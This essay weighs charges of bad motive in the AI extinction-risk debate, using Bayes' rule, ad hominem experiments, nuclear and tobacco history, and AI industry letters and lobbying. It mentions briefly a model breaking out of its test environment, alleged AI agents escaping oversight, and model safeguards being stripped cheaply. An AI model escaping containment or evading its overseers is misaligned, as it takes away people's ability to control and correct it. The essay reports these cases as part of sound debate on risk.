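The history of nuclear power shows that safety work and progress can go together. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in almost all of the radioactive material even though about half of the core had melted. Without it, the accident could have done far more harm to the people nearby and to the industry. Someone can blame regulation for the decline of nuclear power and still value safety features like the containment building.

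The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* makes this case to people who favour technology. Early carmakers sold cars without seat belts, and many X-ray technicians lost their hands before anyone thought to shield the machines. People later learned to test products before selling them, which the essay describes as an achievement of progress. The essay contrasts two ways of regulating AI. An agency could demand proof of safety before approving anything, but the essay warns that this could stall AI for decades, as it says happened with nuclear power. Or regulators could allow a cautious, gradual rollout, as they did with self-driving cars.

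Self-driving cars are a reassuring model because one faulty car can kill only a few people, and engineers can then fix the rest. Fixing faults after a failure would suit most uses of AI, but not a system that might cause extinction the first time it failed.

For AI systems that could cause extinction, some of the researchers in Hatz's review recommend affirmative safety, a principle from nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that certain risks are below a preset limit. Nuclear regulators can apply it because engineers know a good deal about how pipes and pumps fail. Nobody yet has a comparable way to calculate the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Until someone does, a strict version of the rule would effectively ban such systems, while a lax version would let developers rely on their own guesses.

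## What a charge of bad motive can prove

There is no reliable way to calculate the risk from superintelligence, so most people have to decide whose judgement to trust. Critics use the tobacco accusation to urge distrust of AI companies and the anti-nuclear accusation to urge distrust of safety advocates.

### Testimony and argument

Testimony is a statement that a listener accepts because of who made it. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% without a calculation that anyone else could repeat, so the number is only as reliable as his judgement and honesty. An argument gives reasons that a listener can check, and they are equally good or bad whoever gives them. Someone might distrust Andrew Ng because he has spent his career building AI. But his claim that fear of nuclear power led to millions of deaths depends on how many reactors went unbuilt, why, and how many people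 coal kills, and his motives don't affect any of those facts.

Most scientific evidence is partly checkable and partly taken on trust. Someone reading an AI company's safety report can check whether the conclusions follow from the results, but has to trust that the company ran the tests as described and didn't leave out others. The company's motive matters most for the parts taken on trust, because readers can't detect selective reporting from the report itself.

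A dispute about second-hand smoke shows the difference. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a study that found no clear link between living with a smoker and dying of a tobacco-related disease. Tobacco money had paid for part of the work, and many critics attacked the researchers for it. One of the researchers, the epidemiologist James Enstrom, responded with his own charge of bad motive. He wrote in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* that his critics wanted to suppress findings that didn't suit their "ideological and political agendas".

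A better objection was that in the years the study covered, people married to non-smokers also breathed a lot of smoke at work and in public. The study was therefore comparing two groups that both breathed smoke, and would have tended to miss any harm. A reader can assess this objection without knowing who paid for the study. The funding was a good reason to look for such a flaw, but it could not show that there was one.

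### What a worthless denial proves

Suppose a company denies that its product is dangerous. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after the denial = odds before × P(denial | danger) / P(denial | no danger)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A fairly honest company might deny the danger 90% of the time if its product were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous, which gives a ratio of 0.22. A listener who initially thought the product was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to about 18% after the denial. If the company would deny the danger in either case, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 50%.

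The probability that the danger is real should not rise above 50% either. A company that always denies danger does so even when its product is safe, so its denial does not show that the danger is real, as people often infer. Jensen Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, and he would probably dismiss fears of extinction whether or not they were justified. His dismissal is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe, but his financial interest is not evidence that it is dangerous.

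The mistake is easy to make because exposing a biased witness often does raise the estimate of the danger. A listener who trusted the company and lowered their estimate to 18% should return to 50% on learning that the company would have denied the danger whether or not it was real. That large increase only cancels reassurance that the listener should never have accepted. To go above 50%, the listener needs evidence that is more likely if the danger is real, such as Claude Teague's 1953 survey for R. J. Reynolds.

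### Warnings from people who profit from alarm

A statement against interest is more persuasive, because people seldom say something that hurts them unless they believe it. Suppose a company with nothing to gain from alarm would warn of a danger 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a listener who thought the danger 10% likely to be real should raise that to 40% after hearing the warning.

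Now suppose the company also gains from alarm, because warnings attract investors or lead to rules that hurt its rivals. It might then warn 70% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. The ratio falls to 1.75, and the same listener should raise their estimate of the danger only to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing are in effect arguing that the real ratio is close to 1.

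If the critics are right about the motive, the warnings are worthless as testimony. That would not show that the danger is small, just as a worthless denial does not show that the danger is large. Someone who hears that Anthropic profits from talk of catastrophe should believe what they would have believed if Anthropic had said nothing.

A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is good evidence that the speaker believes it, but a sincere speaker can still be mistaken. An engineer who reports that a model broke out of its test environment probably knows what happened. An executive who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 20% has no special knowledge of the true figure, so a listener should give the executive's warning less weight than the engineer's report, even if the warning costs the executive a fortune.

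### An experiment on accusations

In practice, people react strongly to charges of bad motive. For *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues had 439 American college students read 24 scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were obscure or invented, so that the students would not already have firm opinions. Half were fillers to disguise the study's purpose. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six came with a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both.

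One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that the researcher, Dr. Martinez, had used no control group. Others read that he had fabricated data, or that the powder's maker had employed him as a consultant for more than eight years. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Barnes and colleagues compared the ratings after each attack with the average rating for the same claim without an attack. They then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults.

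| Attack | Shift against the claim, students | Shift against the claim, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other scientists considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

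The last two shifts were too small to distinguish from zero, and the other four did not differ reliably from one another. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the evidence to do more damage than attacks on the person alone, but a conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as fraud did.

Participants had only Dr. Martinez's word for the claim, so it was reasonable for them to become more doubtful. But treating a consultant's fee like fraud is hard to justify. If he made up the data, the claim has no support left, whereas a paid consultant may still have run a good study. The experiment can't show whether participants went further and took a discredited claim to be false, because Barnes and colleagues didn't ask people what they thought about the foot powder before telling them about Dr. Martinez.

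The second experiment was a successful replication by the same team, but no other team appears to have repeated the study exactly. The closest later test is by van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*. They wrote 16 short news articles in which one expert made a claim and another called it debatable. Sometimes the critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that makes weight-loss pills.

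Among 105 students, average trust in the first expert was 6.32 out of 10 when the critic had such an interest and 6.05 when the critic did not. The difference is small, and according to the paper's abstract, the interest changed the students' belief in the claims but not their trust. Two other groups, of 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public, largely ignored the critic's interest. All three groups took into account whether the critic worked in the relevant field.

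The two studies are hard to compare because one tested attacks on the person making the claim and the other tested descriptions of the person disputing it. Barnes and colleagues also stated the conflict of interest in a separate sentence, while van Antwerpen and colleagues usually included it in the description of the critic's job. Perhaps people care about a conflict of interest mainly when someone points it out to them. If so, an accuser can do a lot of damage to a claim whether or not it is true. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say medical research is full of conflicts of interest.

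Neither study used claims about AI or nuclear power. People who already have strong views on those subjects may give less attention to an attack on their own side.

### People the accusations don't fit

Arvind Narayanan argues that governments should not act on speculative estimates of extinction. A critic could accuse him of serving the AI industry's interests. Some of his co-authors on the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had undisclosed company ties, though Casper and colleagues did not list him among them. But he is well known for criticizing AI companies that oversell their products, as the title of his book, *AI Snake Oil*, suggests. Whatever his motives, people who disagree with him have to show what is wrong with his argument.

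The anti-nuclear accusation also fits some people poorly. From the New World treats people who fear AI as the heirs of the "nuclear Doomers", but Scott Alexander fears AI and thinks that blocking nuclear power was a mistake. Taleb and colleagues feared genetically modified crops much more than reactors. People with a general fear of technology would presumably oppose all of these things. These examples are too few to establish how common such mixed views are among safety advocates, but they show that a person can fear AI for reasons unrelated to reactors.

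The physicist Michael Nielsen considered suspicions about both sides' motives in a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk. People often told him that those who fear AI want publicity or money for their nonprofits, and that sceptics want to get rich and powerful by controlling AI. He calls these explanations "too glib". He says that many prominent people who worry about extinction have given up possible fortunes to do merely well-paid work on safety, and that the sceptics have a much stronger interest in staying alive than in making money.

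His point about sacrifice is good evidence that the people it describes are sincere, but it doesn't cover everyone who warns of extinction. Dario Amodei, for example, runs one of the most valuable AI companies. The point about staying alive shows that sceptics are probably not lying, since few people would knowingly build something that would kill them, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking. Ronald Fisher also wanted to stay alive, and he went on smoking because he doubted that cigarettes caused cancer. Roman Yampolskiy's complaint about sceptics is mostly that they are engaged in wishful thinking.

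Nielsen thinks the disagreement comes mainly from sincere differences in assumptions, and he tries to identify them. In one of his examples, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A sceptic might reply that AI companies will train their systems to refuse, that such a virus may be impossible, or that nobody wants to end the world. Nielsen answers that people can remove a model's safeguards cheaply and that scientists are getting better at combining the traits of viruses. He also points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian he cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people.

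Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions would stop the attack, for instance by screening orders for dangerous DNA and monitoring likely attackers. Societies have usually handled new dangers by responding as problems appeared. Nielsen expects this approach to work in the short term but doubts it will keep working as AI makes dangerous inventions cheaper. Someone who trusts institutions to keep up will fear AI much less than Nielsen does, so the two can disagree without either being corrupt.

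His own views also don't fit either side's supposed interests. He takes existential risk seriously, but he thinks much of the research meant to make AI safe brings dangerous abilities closer.

Some charges of bad motive are well founded, but they depend on evidence about particular people. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* reports that the Portman Group, an alcohol industry organisation, offered five academics large fees to write anonymous critiques of a World Health Organization book on alcohol policy. A whistleblower exposed the offer. The group wanted to influence the debate without readers knowing who was paying, which is much stronger evidence of bad faith than the fact that alcohol companies profit from alcohol. Even so, a paid critique could still have identified a real error in the book.

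### A company can warn of danger and fight the rules

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter about cyberattacks by AI. More than 100 companies signed it, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The signatories warned of a "limited window" to prepare and said hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to "capable defensive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

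The consumer group Public Citizen responded the same day with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. In it, JB Branch, the group's director of federal AI governance, accused the companies of warning about AI while spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. He argued that if the threat is serious enough for urgent government action, it is serious enough for binding rules and independent oversight.

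Branch accuses the companies of hypocrisy, but his argument works only if their warning is true. The companies could reply that they support some rules and oppose others, and that paying for better defences is useful whatever the rules are. In his statement, Branch names no bill that any of them fought, and he treats them all alike, although Amodei had said in June that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

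Other cases give better evidence of the pattern. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models. The AI Now Institute contrasts this cooperation with the fight over California's SB 1047 in the same period, when large parts of the industry opposed binding requirements "with all their might". In May 2025, several technology groups wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the bill that became the RAISE Act. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025), the groups objected that the bill would regulate developers before they released their models. The groups may have had good reasons, but their letter shows that an industry can talk openly about danger and still resist rules meant to reduce it.

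Some signatories of the August letter also stood to gain from alarm, because they sell the defensive AI they wanted governments to provide. That lowers the letter's value as testimony, but this matters less because by then anyone could point to the Hugging Face attack. Public Citizen itself evidently believes in the danger. According to its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), it joined three other nonprofits in November in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and another developer to stop them from developing advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

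### Safety work that weakens oversight

A company can also use safety work to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. The first is to use a protective technology to escape existing law. For example, a company that encrypts users' messages so that even its own staff cannot read them protects users' privacy, but also avoids the expense of handing messages over to the police. The second is to influence future law by persuading lawmakers that the company's voluntary safety measures are enough.

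Their best example of the latter is how companies describe safety tests. In their own policies, AI developers present these tests as rigorous. Anthropic says they provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do. But when California was considering SB 1047, Amodei called the newness of the science of testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI had also called such testing "nascent" and urged the US government to help develop it.

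These positions are not strictly contradictory, because a test may be good enough for a company that can improve it every few months but too crude to write into a law that might last for decades. Still, if the tests are too immature for lawmakers to rely on, the public should be equally careful about relying on a company's promise to stop when a test shows danger.

Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the technologies fail to protect people. Their evidence comes mainly from public statements, so it shows how companies benefit from safety work better than why they do it. The encryption example shows that whether a technology protects people is a separate question from why a company adopted it, since users get real privacy even if the company's main aim was to save money.

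Yew and Judge also describe companies asking for open-source AI to be exempt from regulation, a request the European Union largely granted. Ng, by contrast, complains that big developers exaggerate danger to suppress open-source competitors. Both could be true, because companies that give models away and companies that sell access to them want different rules.

### When both accusations are true

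In the nuclear power debate, officials hid a danger while their critics exaggerated it. The Atomic Energy Commission was still withholding its most alarming accident study when Ernest Sternglass made his false claims about fallout and infant deaths. Exposing either one would not have shown the public whether the other was honest. Fossil fuel interests probably exploited the Chernobyl accident later, but their motives did not change the fact that the reactor had exploded.

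The same could happen with AI. OpenAI might have ignored signs that its agents were escaping, as California alleges, while some campaigners overstate how much water data centres use.

The two accusations conflict only when they concern the same rule. According to premise T4, doubt has delayed justified regulation, while the anti-nuclear accusation implies that regulating AI would do more harm than it prevents. A single rule can't be both justified and, on the same evidence, more harmful than the danger it prevents. But someone could consistently believe that AI companies have wrongly delayed a duty to report serious incidents and that a national ban on new data centres would do more harm than good. Each rule needs its own estimate of benefits and harms, which can't be inferred from the motives of the people arguing over the rule.
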